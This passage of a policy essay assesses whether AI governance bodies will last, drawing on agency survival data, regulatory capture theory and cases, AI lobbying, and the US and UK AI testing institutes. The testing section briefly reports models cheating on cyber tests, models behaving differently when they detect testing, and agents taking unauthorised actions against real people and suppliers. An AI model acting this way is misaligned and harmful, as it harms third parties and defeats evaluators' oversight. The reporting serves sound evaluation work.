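A reasonable starting estimate is therefore that a new American agency has about a one-in-three chance of surviving with a statute and a one-in-five chance without. The 11-point difference probably overstates how much a statute would improve an existing office's chances, since Congress tends to legislate for agencies that already have support. Lewis also mentions a gap of 20 to 30 points at fifty years, but the published coefficient implies a gap of at most 14 points at any age.

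These estimates have other weaknesses. The data end in 1997, so only agencies founded before 1968 could be observed for thirty years, and estimates for later agencies depend heavily on the assumed shape of the survival curve. The sample leaves out research institutions, advisory bodies and offices too small for the government's directory, and some AI testing bodies look more like those than like a typical agency. Combining protective features also produces implausibly confident estimates. A statutory regulatory commission with fixed terms, party balance and exemption from budget review gets a survival estimate of about 97%, based on very few cases.

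In 2025 President Trump dismissed members of independent commissions before their fixed terms had ended, so a fixed term may now offer less protection than it did in Lewis's period. All the American figures come from a system in which Congress and the president can block each other, and they may be too optimistic for a country where one parliamentary majority can abolish an agency. However, the studies count many mergers and successions as deaths. The odds that someone in government will still be doing the work in thirty years are therefore better than one in three, though the studies don't measure how much better.

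### Alive, but doing what?

Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, sorted international economic organisations since 1950 by how active they were. About 52% were functioning, nearly 38% were "zombies" that still existed but did very little, and 10% were essentially dead. Counting every organisation that still existed would give a survival rate of 90%, but about two in five of those were zombies. Organisations were more likely to stay active if their secretariats could attract talented staff and make policy with some freedom. Gray notes that others do nothing in their original field but persist because they have taken on new missions.

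Inactive bodies sometimes start working again. The Arab Maghreb Union, a North African organization, stopped holding meetings in 1994 and resumed them in 2012. The ten-year rule would have classed it as dead from about 2004.

Nobody seems to have made a similar count for American agencies. Carpenter and Lewis mention that budget cuts can leave an agency "effectively dead" while it still exists in law, but they consider this rare and often a prelude to formal closure. OSHA, which still enforces chemical limits from 1971, would count as a survivor in data like theirs. Insulation may also protect an agency's existence better than its policies. Lewis cites research showing that presidents took about two years on average to gain control of the National Labor Relations Board through appointments, even though its members serve fixed terms. Among 142 independent federal agencies, those that adapted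 proactively were more likely to end, so some survivors may have lasted by avoiding difficult changes.

In a policy brief for the United Nations University, Gray proposes judging international organisations by comparing their meetings and activities with their own past record. This would detect a body that had become less active, but not one that was just as active and had begun to serve the companies it was supposed to control.

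## Do regulators come to serve the industries they regulate?

Some regulators come to serve the industries they regulate, but the best-known American cases stem more from how Congress or the agency arranged the work than from the agency's age. If age were the main cause, an AI regulator founded today would probably be serving its industry by 2056. If bad arrangements are the main cause, that could happen by 2031, but a later government could undo the damage.

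### Explanations of capture

The idea that regulators decline with age owes most to the political scientist Marver Bernstein, whose *Regulating Business by Independent Commission* (1955) described a life cycle with four stages. In gestation, years of public anger over an abuse lead to a law, which is often a vague compromise. In youth, the commission is eager but inexperienced, the companies it regulates have better lawyers, and the reformers who won the law turn to other causes. In maturity, the commission deals almost entirely with the industry and begins to treat the industry's health as its own responsibility. In old age, it defends existing arrangements on a shrinking budget until a scandal or emergency forces a change.

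Posner (1974), in *Theories of Economic Regulation*, found this account incomplete. It doesn't explain why an industry strong enough to capture an agency couldn't stop Congress from creating it, why customers, who also have a stake in regulation, don't capture the agency instead, or which industry wins when one agency regulates several rivals. Posner also offered an explanation of decline that doesn't require capture. Bargaining among many legislators takes time and effort, so as new problems arrive, they have less time to supervise the agencies they created earlier. An agency could therefore slacken with age even if no company lobbied it. Decline alone is poor evidence of capture because both explanations predict much the same pattern.

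The economist George Stigler (1971) treated regulation as something that industries buy from politicians, and a regulator's age plays no part in his theory. The state can force people to do things, and companies can profit from that power through subsidies, limits on new competitors, rules that hold back substitute products, and fixed prices. They usually prefer limits on new competitors to subsidies, because newcomers would claim a share of any subsidy.

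Companies can outspend the public on influencing regulators because each company has more at stake than any customer. Suppose a rule costs each of ten million customers an extra $10 a year, and ten companies share the $100 million. Each company gains $10 million, enough to pay for lobbyists and campaign donations, while no customer would spend more than $10 to fight the rule. An industry could therefore control its regulator from the day the regulator is created.

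Stigler's evidence was thin. He found that states where trucks competed with railroads on short routes had stricter limits on truck weight, and inferred that the railroads had obtained those limits. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, point out that such states may have been more crowded, which would make heavy trucks more dangerous. What Congress did later also fitted the theory badly. In the 1970s it passed environmental and safety laws that industry opposed, and soon afterwards it removed many of the barriers to entry that companies had supposedly obtained.

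Later scholars looked at how officials learn about an industry. The political scientist Nolan McCarty argues that in complicated fields regulators depend on companies for specialised information, so policy can tilt towards the industry even when every official wants to serve the public. Such policy may still be better than banning the activity or leaving it unregulated. James Kwak, a law professor, describes "cultural capture", in which officials absorb the industry's outlook and sincerely believe that its agenda is good for everyone.

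Careers can have a similar effect. *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* (De Chiara and Schwarz) models a company that can influence officials with bribes or with well-paid jobs later. Jobs may work better because everyone can see that the company rewards friendly officials. No one has to make an explicit deal, so ordinary anti-corruption rules miss the practice. *The Life Cycle of Regulatory Agencies* (Martimort, 1999) models capture that grows out of repeated dealings between an agency and an interest group. These models give the best theoretical reason to expect a long wait to make capture worse.

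### What would prove it?

Capture is an easy accusation to make, because almost any regulation benefits some company. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, therefore require three kinds of evidence:

- an account of the public interest that critics could show to be wrong;
- a shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's;
- intentional action by the industry, effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

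Under Carpenter and Moss's standard, a motive is not enough to prove capture, and neither is a benefit, since companies can gain from a rule by accident. Carpenter and Moss admit that their standard may miss some real cases. It is especially hard to meet for cultural capture, which leaves few records of anyone's intent. Carpenter suggests in ProMarket that one possible way to judge the public interest is by what Congress intended in its statutes.

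They also separate weak capture from strong. Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, write B for a regulation's benefits, K for its costs, C for the loss that capture causes, and η for the smallest net benefit that would justify having the regulation. Capture is strong when

B − K − C < η.

If a rule has benefits of 100 and costs of 60, and η is zero, it is still worth having when capture destroys 15, but the public is better off without it when capture destroys 50. Moss and Carpenter suspect that strong capture is rare. They also think companies now try to weaken rules, which they call "corrosive capture", more often than they try to use them against competitors.

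### The Interstate Commerce Commission

Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC) in 1887 to regulate railroads. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, wrote to a railroad president advising him not to try to abolish it. Olney predicted that the older the commission got, the more it would take "the business and railroad view of things". Scholars have quoted this letter ever since as proof that industries capture regulators as they age. Carpenter and Moss point out that it records only what one interested observer expected. Olney also observed that the courts had already limited the commission's powers, a source of weakness unrelated to its age.

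The prediction did not hold over the next few decades. According to Posner, railroads had supported the 1887 Act because it banned the price discrimination that was undermining their cartels. But later amendments, which the commission typically requested, were if anything less favourable to the railroads, and in 1906 the Hepburn Act gave the commission power to set maximum rates.

The commission began protecting carriers after Congress gave it new instructions. In 1920 Congress told it to set rates that would give railroads a fair return. In 1935 Congress added trucking, and new trucking companies then needed the commission's approval to enter the business. American Heritage's *The Controversial World Of The Regulatory Agencies* attributes the 1935 change to a crisis in trucking and to the difficulty of regulating railroads while their main competitors went unregulated. The commission was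 48 years old by then, and its age may have made it more receptive to protecting carriers, but most of the harm came from the 1935 law. Stigler thought that blaming the commission for favouring carriers was like blaming a grocery chain for selling groceries. In 1980 Congress removed many of the controls on railroads and trucks, and in 1995 it abolished the commission.

### The Civil Aeronautics Board

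The Civil Aeronautics Board controlled the routes and fares of US airlines under a 1938 law that the industry had requested. Between 1950 and 1974 it received 79 applications to start new scheduled airlines and approved none. Airlines that flew only within California or Texas, which the board did not control, charged roughly half as much for comparable trips.

Carpenter and Moss consider this the American case closest to meeting their standard, though they find the airlines' intent and action hard to prove. In 1975 Donald Baker, a Justice Department official, told a Senate hearing that the agency's broad discretion, and how the agency had used it, were to blame. The board had protected existing airlines from its early years, so the damage came from a design choice and owed little to the board's age.

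The board recovered quickly. President Carter made the economist Alfred Kahn its chairman in 1977, and the Cato Institute's *Alfred Kahn* calls him the father of airline deregulation. The board began to allow discounts and new routes. Congress ended most of the board's powers in 1978, and the board closed at the start of 1985. The discretion that Baker had blamed also let a new chairman change course without waiting for a statute. Wide power to update its rules would expose an AI regulator to the same risk, but would also give it a similar chance to correct itself.

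### The Federal Aviation Administration and Boeing

A separate agency, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), regulates aviation safety and has for decades relied on manufacturers' employees to certify aircraft. It used to approve individual Boeing engineers for this work, who reported to FAA staff. Under a system that Boeing adopted in 2009, the company chose and managed the engineers, and the FAA supervised the company's certification office. By 2018 Boeing was certifying 96% of its own work, an agency official told *The New York Times*.

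Boeing's 737 MAX had new software that could push its nose down based on a single sensor's reading. Boeing made the software more powerful during development without fully informing the FAA. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the software. A House committee also found, in 2020, that FAA managers sometimes overruled their own technical experts in Boeing's favour.

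The FAA case meets much of Carpenter and Moss's standard for corrosive capture. Congress had given the FAA a clear duty to put safety first, oversight had shifted towards the manufacturer, and industry had lobbied for more delegation. Deceiving the FAA wasn't the same as capturing it, but the deception worked partly because FAA engineers saw so little of the work themselves. The way oversight was designed caused most of the damage, within ten years. Time contributed less directly, as aircraft software became more complex and the FAA struggled to keep enough specialists. The capture was also weak in Moss and Carpenter's sense, since flying remained very safe and few people would rather have had no FAA.

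After the 737 MAX crashes, the FAA stopped letting Boeing issue the final safety certificate for each new MAX. A 2020 law also required the agency to approve each company employee who certifies aircraft on its behalf. In September 2025 the FAA let Boeing issue some certificates again, which could equally reflect better manufacturing or less vigilance by the agency.

### Regulators that resisted or recovered

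Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, whose work Moss and Carpenter describe, asked why the Food and Drug Administration, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Department of Agriculture had kept some independence from the industries they deal with. The federal firearms bureau had much less independence from gun dealers. The more independent agencies had their own scientific expertise and a wide range of allies. The Food and Drug Administration is a century old, so an agency can last a long time without being captured by industry.

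Outside attention also revives enforcement. Sanford Gordon and Catherine Hafer found that American mine safety regulators became more aggressive after well-publicised disasters, and that political appointees affected enforcement in addition to any influence the industry had.

Weingast (1978), in *A Representative Legislature and Regulatory Agency Capture*, offers a theory of such revivals. Politicians respond to groups whose votes depend on an issue. When a mass movement fades, the industry is the only group still offering rewards, and the agency's policy moves towards it. If the movement returns, policy can move back.

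Weingast tested the theory on the budgets of five agencies. He reasoned that serving scattered consumers costs more than serving an organised industry, so an agency's budget should reflect whom Congress wants it to help. The theory explained four of the budgets better than Bernstein's or Stigler's did, but none of the three explained the Food and Drug Administration's. The results were tentative, and a budget is only a rough sign of what legislators intend.

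### Industry influence on AI policy

AI has several features that make capture likely. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) lists rapid innovation, companies that know far more than regulators, and the concentration of resources in a few companies. Bernstein described a related problem in the early 1960s in *The Regulatory Process*. When an industry's technology is unstable and largely untested, the line between regulating it and promoting it can disappear. He gave the examples of nuclear reactors and vaccines. No company wants to sell an unsafe one, so the agency and the company easily come to see their interests as the same.

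The first detailed study of capture in American AI policy appeared in 2024, when that policy consisted mainly of an executive order and voluntary commitments. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting as a channel of industry influence, 13 mentioned advocacy, ten mentioned academic capture, and nine mentioned information management. Seven mentioned cultural capture through companies' prestige, and seven mentioned influence over the media. The experts worried most about absent or weak regulation, or rules that favoured some goals over others. The counts reflect which channels the experts had noticed, not how well any channel worked.

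OpenAI's disclosed spending on federal lobbying rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024 and about $3 million in 2025. Election spending was far larger. Stan (2026), in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, reported that super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums, were trying to block state AI rules and punish the legislators behind them. The two largest AI super PAC networks spent $50.7 million on the 2026 primaries, according to an analysis of official records by The Intercept, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). That included $21.3 million spent supporting or opposing one candidate for Congress, Alex Bores. Bores, who had written an AI bill in New York's legislature, lost in June.

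Of the two networks, Leading the Future opposes state regulation and got much of its money from an OpenAI executive and investors in the company. Public First supports candidates who favour AI rules, and Anthropic gave it $20 million. The $50.7 million therefore reflects a fight within the industry as well as pressure on the public. It is also unclear whether the spending caused Bores's defeat. Still, other legislators could see that backing a similar bill might draw heavy spending against them, and some models of capture rely on this kind of threat.

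The RAISE Act, which Bores wrote, comes closer to a test of capture. The version that the New York legislature passed in 2025 set maximum fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Technology companies and investors lobbied against it, and the version that Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to in December set the maximums at $1 million and $3 million. If the legislature's bill represents the public interest, the rules shifted towards industry, and the lobbying was deliberate. It is harder to show that the lobbying caused the shift, because Hochul also wanted New York's rules to resemble California's.

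The AI super PACs' spending did not always succeed. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that by late October the super PACs were changing tactics, facing a bipartisan backlash. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most of the Republicans the super PACs had backed lost in November.

People also move between government and the AI companies. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, joined Anthropic in 2025. Rishi Sunak, who set up Britain's institute as prime minister, became an adviser to Microsoft and Anthropic the same year. Nobody has traced an official decision to the prospect of such a job, but the mechanism in De Chiara and Schwarz's model requires only that other officials notice where their predecessors go.

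Reliance on company data may be the most serious weakness. *Law Proofing the Future* observes that policymakers who know little about AI ask the dominant companies for expertise, and that those companies have their own interests. Even METR, with access inside Anthropic, had to leave most of its best evidence out of its published assessment. A public regulator would need legal powers to do better.

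Critics of AI regulation make the opposite charge, that large companies want safety rules to burden smaller competitors. Stigler's theory makes this plausible, and requiring a licence to train models could have that effect. But compute thresholds exempt most small developers, and the largest known pro-industry election effort opposed regulation. Corrosive capture also fits better with chip companies trying to loosen export limits on computers and AI companies preferring to write their own safety policies.

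### Does a long wait make capture more likely?

Over thirty years, an AI regulator would have more repeated dealings with companies, more of its staff would go to work for them, and public attention would have more time to fade. Weingast replies that attention can return, and the aviation and mining cases support this. But the tightest control over the final certificates for Boeing's 737 MAX lasted just under six years. If that were typical and a major incident occurred once a decade, the tighter oversight would be absent about 40% of the time. That figure rests on only one case, but the pattern fits Weingast's model.

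Laws last longer than the public attention that produces them. Moss and Carpenter cite the 1980 Superfund law on toxic waste, which Congress passed over the chemical industry's vehement objections after the press exposed contamination at Love Canal. The 2020 aviation law remained in force after the FAA relaxed some of its own controls. Occasional public attention can still produce lasting improvements if someone has a good bill ready.

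AI incidents may be harder to learn from than air crashes. An air crash is public, and investigators recover the flight recorders. The records of an AI failure are usually on a company's servers, and the company may be the only one that knows about the failure. Incidents can renew oversight of AI only if companies have to report them and someone independent can examine the records.

A longer wait for transformative AI probably raises the risk of regulatory capture, but by less than poor institutional design does. Regulators already depend on companies for data and expertise, so capture is also a risk if transformative AI arrives in five years. In the American record, the best protection is a regulator's own technical expertise, which takes years to build. Much of that expertise would come too late if transformative AI arrived in 2031, but it could be useful for decades if the date were 2056.

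## Will government bodies that test AI models stay useful?

Government bodies that test AI models could stay useful for decades, but almost none of their current tests will. Their lasting work is to measure what models can do and to keep staff who know how to measure it. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the American body now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) both date from November 2023, and they have fared very differently in the three years since.

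### How tests go out of date

A test of ability stops being useful when the best models pass nearly all of it, because it can no longer tell a strong model from a stronger one. METR's November 2026 report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, gives a sense of the speed. METR tracks the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes half the time. On mostly software tasks that length now doubles about every 3.6 months, and public models reach up to 27 hours on METR's newest and hardest tasks. A tenfold increase then takes

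3.6 × log₂(10) ≈ 12 months.

So a test whose longest tasks are ten times beyond today's models would run out in about a year.

Longer tasks also cost more to build. Suppose a tester pays three skilled people to attempt each of 100 tasks, to learn how long each task takes. If each attempt takes 27 hours, the total is 8,100 hours, or about four and a half years of one person's work. Tasks ten times as long would take about 45 years. Comparing models with people is also becoming less useful, since models usually match or beat the skilled people who tried METR's coding and optimisation tasks.

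Test scores can mislead even before models reach the top score. In 2026 AISI found that raising the cap on an AI agent's compute during a test changes its measured ability and how fast the best models seem to improve. Scores from 2024 and 2026 may therefore not be comparable. AISI also found models cheating in every one of its cyber tests. Models may also behave differently when they can tell they are being tested, as Volkswagen's diesel cars did.

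Publishing a test tends to make it less useful, because models learn the tests that circulate widely. Scale AI, a company that builds tests and training data, agreed to work with the American centre, CAISSI, in February 2025, and they released their first joint test, on chemistry, twenty months later. The test, DualChem, has 600 questions, and the best models answer about 67% of them correctly, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Scale keeps the questions secret so that models don't learn them. In July, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency that houses CAISSI, announced a programme with exclusive test data, as Kelley (2026) reported in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*. However, outsiders can't check a secret test, and running it on a company's servers may reveal the questions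 to the company.

Testing AI models has itself become dangerous. By late September 2026 AISI had disclosed that, during a routine cyber test, AI agents took sustained and unauthorised action against real people and organisations. It has since tightened the security of its testing systems and published what remains to be done. A body that had only inherited a list of test questions could not have done this work.

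If progress stalled and transformative AI took thirty years to arrive, a good test might stay useful for much longer, though leaks and changes in how people use models would still make it less useful over time.

### Secure computers and safe cars

Government testing has also fallen behind other technologies. In 1983 the US Defense Department published criteria for judging the security of computer systems, known as the Orange Book. It sorted systems into seven classes, from D, with minimal protection, up to A1, which required a mathematically verified design. Government staff did the testing, and it was slow. Windows NT 3.5 got its C2 rating in July 1995, two months after Microsoft had released the next version, and the rating applied only to machines with no network connection. Windows NT 4.0 went on sale in 1996 and got its C2 rating in December 1999, less than three months before Windows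 2000 went on sale.

Another problem with the Orange Book was that it was written for large shared computers, on which a user with a low security clearance must not read highly classified files. By the 1990s most buyers wanted to protect networked personal computers.

The United States, Canada and four European countries replaced it with the Common Criteria, which they first issued in 1996 and which became an international standard in 1999. The new scheme provided a general language for writing security requirements, so a new type of product needed only a new set of requirements. Licensed private laboratories took over the testing. The scheme was adaptable but slow. Windows 2000 got its certificate in October 2002, 32 months after it went on sale and a year after its successor, Windows XP, did. Certificates now expire after five years, in recognition that they become outdated. The Common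 Criteria have survived well as an institution, and about thirty countries still recognise one another's certificates, but they have been less useful for showing buyers whether current software is safe.

Crash testing kept up better. In 1979, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration began crashing new cars into a wall at 35 miles per hour and publishing the results, and in 1993 it began converting the results into ratings of one to five stars. Manufacturers designed for the test, and by the mid-2000s roughly nine in ten cars earned four or five stars in the frontal crash, so buyers learned little from the ratings. For 2011 models, the agency made high ratings harder to earn by adding a smaller female dummy and a crash into a pole. Only two of the first thirty or so cars tested under the new system earned five stars overall.

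The agency could do this because it still had a crash programme, engineers and years of data, and had to replace only the scale. Even so, it was slow. The frontal scale had lasted seventeen model years, and the agency proposed another overhaul in 2015 but did not settle on a revision until 2024. AI testers would have to revise their tests at least ten times as often.

Most cars came to earn five stars in safety tests, which meant that the roads were safer and the test had partly done its job. If most AI models pass a test of hacking ability, however, the danger has grown and testers can no longer tell by how much.

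### The American centre

The US Commerce Department set up the AI Safety Institute inside NIST without an act of Congress. *US AI Safety Institute* (2025) puts the institute's initial budget at $10 million and dates its first formal agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, to August 2024. Late that year, the institute and its British counterpart jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release.

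In June 2025, the new administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation, and promised that standards would no longer limit innovators. The centre would keep testing models for national security risks, such as help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. It would also test Chinese and other foreign models and oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad.

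MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, called the change a continuation of the core mission under a new name, while Carvao (2025) saw a move away from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and global competition. The testing did continue, which supports MacKenzie, but Carvao described the centre's purpose more accurately. A March 2026 presentation (NIST, 2026) listed five focus areas for the centre. Two concerned the spread of American AI, and none mentioned models escaping their makers' control.

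The second renaming followed an order of 29 September 2026 that told federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence". NIST even applied the term to its general page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), which it last edited on 30 September. The centre's remit hardly changed. The list of duties in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* is nearly word for word the 2025 list, with "SI" in place of "AI".

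The centre's leadership was less stable than its remit. In April 2026 the administration hired a director and fired that person within days, according to an Associated Press story published by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). The replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. A department official said the appointment had always been interim, and the department expected to name a permanent director within weeks (Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026). In November the director of NIST was still filling in.

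The centre also became less open. *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) described press reports in June that the administration had told the centre to stop publishing assessments of what leading models can do. But on 17 July NIST (2026) still released an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. In *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI judged the model probably the most capable with openly available weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) when it was released, and about level overall with an OpenAI model from six months earlier. A week later, UK AISI and CAISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), on another Chinese model.

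Both of those models are Chinese. If the pattern holds, Americans will be able to read their government's findings about foreign models but not about the models most of them use. In August, members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped.

CAISSI still publishes work on testing methods. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), open for comment until February 2027, covers how to measure "uplift", the help a model gives someone beyond what they already know. Testing methods stay useful longer than test results, so this work is useful preparation if transformative AI is thirty years away. It does little to help the public judge the models on sale now.

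### Does closeness to power help?

The White House also became more involved in running the centre in 2026. Around April, Lutnick invited two White House officials, the science adviser Michael Kratsios and the national cyber director Sean Cairncross, to manage the centre jointly with the Commerce Department. By October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior staff to the White House to report to Kratsios and Cairncross, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). In November two former officials told the Associated Press that staff had been asked to report informally to the White House.

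There is a reasonable argument for the move. A test result is of little use unless someone acts on it, and the people who could delay a dangerous model work in the White House. A White House official told The Information that the reason was trouble coordinating with the Commerce Department. Others quoted by ABC News think being closer to the president could bring the centre prominence and money. If transformative AI is five years away, access to a few powerful people might be more useful than any formal protection.

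The White House could alter or bury findings to please the industry. When a testing centre's reports are secret, outsiders can't tell whether this is happening or whether anyone heeds the centre. The White House had also not published its voluntary framework for testing frontier models a month after finishing it, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September. Officials later refused to hand over key documents, despite an agreement that followed a lawsuit by the Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

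Secrecy has some justification, since a report on how well a model finds security holes could show attackers which model to use. Yet Britain published such a report on Claude Mythos Preview in April. A bigger budget would be one sign that closeness was helping CAISI, but its budget was still $10 million in November.

The argument for being close to the White House gets much weaker over thirty years. American agencies are at most risk when the presidency changes party, and a centre known as one president's testing office would be an easy target for the next. An office can survive in the White House, as Kratsios's Office of Science and Technology Policy has since 1976, but Congress created that office by statute.

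### The British institute

AISI's budget is about eight times CAISI's. DSIT (2025), the British science and technology ministry, allocated it £66 million for 2025/26 and £60 million for each of the next four years. But if prices rise 2% a year, the 2029/30 budget will buy about a sixth less than the 2025/26 budget. Testing is also getting more expensive as the tasks get longer.

AISI's legal position is no stronger. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* describes it as a directorate of the ministry, so a minister could merge or close it without asking Parliament. Britain has renamed its institute too, changing "Safety" to "Security" in February 2025. But the institute has survived two changes of prime minister, one of which also changed the governing party. Its directors can also write publicly to the prime minister, as in de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham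 from AI Security Institute* (2026).

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gets access to models by agreement with the companies that make them. At the end of 2025 it listed partnerships with Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere, and Microsoft joined in May 2026. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* describes parallel work with the American and British bodies. Any of these companies could withdraw. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes AISI as being on a delicate path while calls for regulation grow. If Parliament gave AISI the power to demand access to models, it would no longer depend on goodwill, but it might lose the informal conversations with company researchers that help its staff learn what to test.

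The main difference between the two bodies is AISI's output. In September 2026 AISI published a damaging finding about the leading product of its partner OpenAI, reporting that in simulations GPT-6 Astra attacked software suppliers without permission more often than earlier OpenAI models. It also publishes its testing software, starting with a toolkit called Inspect in 2024, so other governments can build on its work even if Britain stops paying for it. Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) quotes the technology secretary on the interest the Mythos test had attracted abroad.

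Independence from industry is a weaker point. The package that HM Treasury announced on 24 October in *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) includes a new biosecurity laboratory. OpenAI and Anthropic will supply up to £200 million of resources for it, according to EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026). That is more than three times AISI's annual budget. The laboratory may do excellent work, but officials who need the companies' contributions will find it harder to publish unfavourable results about the companies' models.

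### Why NIST has lasted

CAISI's parent agency, NIST, has survived for 125 years. Congress created it in 1901 as the National Bureau of Standards and renamed it in 1988. It calibrates instruments, sells reference materials of known composition and keeps official time, so companies in nearly every industry rely on it. It has made few enemies because it mostly does not regulate. Its statute makes measurement its purpose but does not tie it to any one method.

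In 1953 the Bureau faced a crisis much like CAISSI's. Its scientists had tested AD-X2, a powder that supposedly revived car batteries, and found it did nothing. The maker complained, and the new secretary of commerce, Sinclair Weeks, forced out the Bureau's director, Allen Astin. Hundreds of the Bureau's scientists threatened to resign, scientific societies protested, and Weeks reinstated Astin within months. A committee of the National Academy of Sciences then upheld the Bureau's work.

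A director of CAISI, a $10 million centre with unpublished results, would lack two protections that Astin had. The Bureau had a large scientific staff who could threaten to leave together, and other laboratories could buy the product it was testing and test it themselves.

NIST is one case, and it is well known because it survived. Congress abolished the US Bureau of Mines, which was also a technical agency. Still, Britain's budget shows a similar preference for general measurement. The National Measurement System, which funds the country's measurement laboratories, will get £558 million over four years, compared with £240 million for AISI over the same period, and the System's annual budget is due to rise.

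Because CAISSI is inside NIST, much of the AI testing work could also continue elsewhere in the agency if a future president closed CAISSI. A different NIST division runs the programme with exclusive test data, and NIST lists work on AI measurement by several of its groups. Moving CAISSI's senior staff to the White House would weaken that protection.

### Accrediting private testers

Some reformers would rather have private testers under public supervision. *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026), by Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditing firms that meet minimum standards, collect fees from AI companies that opt in, and assign them auditors. Garcia and Siegel Singh argue that recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent, so a government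 testing agency would be more exposed to party politics than it once was. Their claim that safety now rests "entirely" on tests by companies or their chosen vendors overlooks AISI's published work, but it fairly describes most of the industry.

Assigning the auditors is the best part of the plan. Under the Common Criteria, a software maker chooses its laboratory and pays it. The security researcher Ross Anderson complained for years that makers would shop around for the most lenient laboratory. Licensing did not solve this, because a laboratory could meet every formal requirement and still compete by asking fewer questions. A clearinghouse that chose the auditor would remove much of that temptation, but auditors would still want the industry to keep opting in.

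The weakness of an opt-in fee is that a company expecting a bad result can stay out unless customers or the law require an audit. Governments can create demand through their own purchasing. Much of the demand for Common Criteria certification came from rules about what governments could buy, and CAISI has already agreed to help the agency that handles much federal purchasing test AI before the government buys it. Large buyers could sustain a testing scheme through decades of public indifference, but they could also turn it into a formality, with companies collecting certificates that nobody reads.

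Accreditation would not replace government testers, because someone has to decide each year what counts as a competent test, and an accreditor without its own experts would have to rely on the industry's. NIST already accredits laboratories in many fields, including those that test software under the Common Criteria, so the government could build on existing programs.

Congress can act quickly after a scandal. After Enron collapsed, it created a board in 2002 to oversee company auditors, and the board was inspecting audit firms within two years. An AI clearinghouse founded in 2027 might be working by 2029, in time for the five-year case but with little experience. It would suit the thirty-year case better if it kept its supporters, but that could be difficult. In 2025, Republicans in Congress tried to abolish the audit board. In the meantime, the clearinghouse could accredit the outside auditors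 that AI companies have promised to hire.

### How the testers do on the five tests

Companies are not obliged to submit models to either body, so testing depends on their consent. That is tolerable if transformative AI is five years away, while a handful of firms lead and most of them cooperate. In thirty years, the leaders could be firms that have never signed a testing agreement. Testers could still examine any model whose weights are public. AISI found in July 2026 that recent open models matched the cyber abilities of the best closed models from four to seven months earlier. If all the companies with closed models withdrew tomorrow, testers would be about half a year behind. That delay could be disastrous in 2031 if AI were improving at today's pace, but it would hardly matter in a slow transition, provided that developers kept releasing open models.

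Evaluation bodies are better at updating their work than almost any other institution in AI governance, because their staff can replace a test without asking a legislature, a court or the public. Only money and skill limit them, so a flat budget does more damage to them than it would to an office that enforces a fixed rule.

Neither body is well insulated from ministers or from the companies that give it access to their models. I judge their independence by what they publish rather than by their formal status, and by that measure AISI is much more independent than CAISSI.

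The legal basis is weak in both countries. An American agency created by executive action has about a one-in-five chance of lasting thirty years in its original form, and CAISSI's chance is probably lower, since it has already been renamed twice and lost at least two directors. It is much more likely that some part of the American government will be testing AI models in 2056, because the need is obvious and NIST will probably still exist. AISI's funding is planned only until March 2030, which covers most of the five-year case. A short statute in each country would help both bodies. It could require them to measure what AI models can do and publish what they find, with narrow exceptions for dangerous details, and it should not name any particular test.

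Evaluation bodies become useful quickly. Within months of its founding, AISI was testing models before their release, and its staff are better at the work now than they were then. The same people would be useful if transformative AI arrived in 2031, and they could train their successors if it arrived in 2056, so funding them is a good bet either way. The hard part is keeping them, since the companies whose models they test can pay far more.

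## Will rules triggered by computing power keep working?

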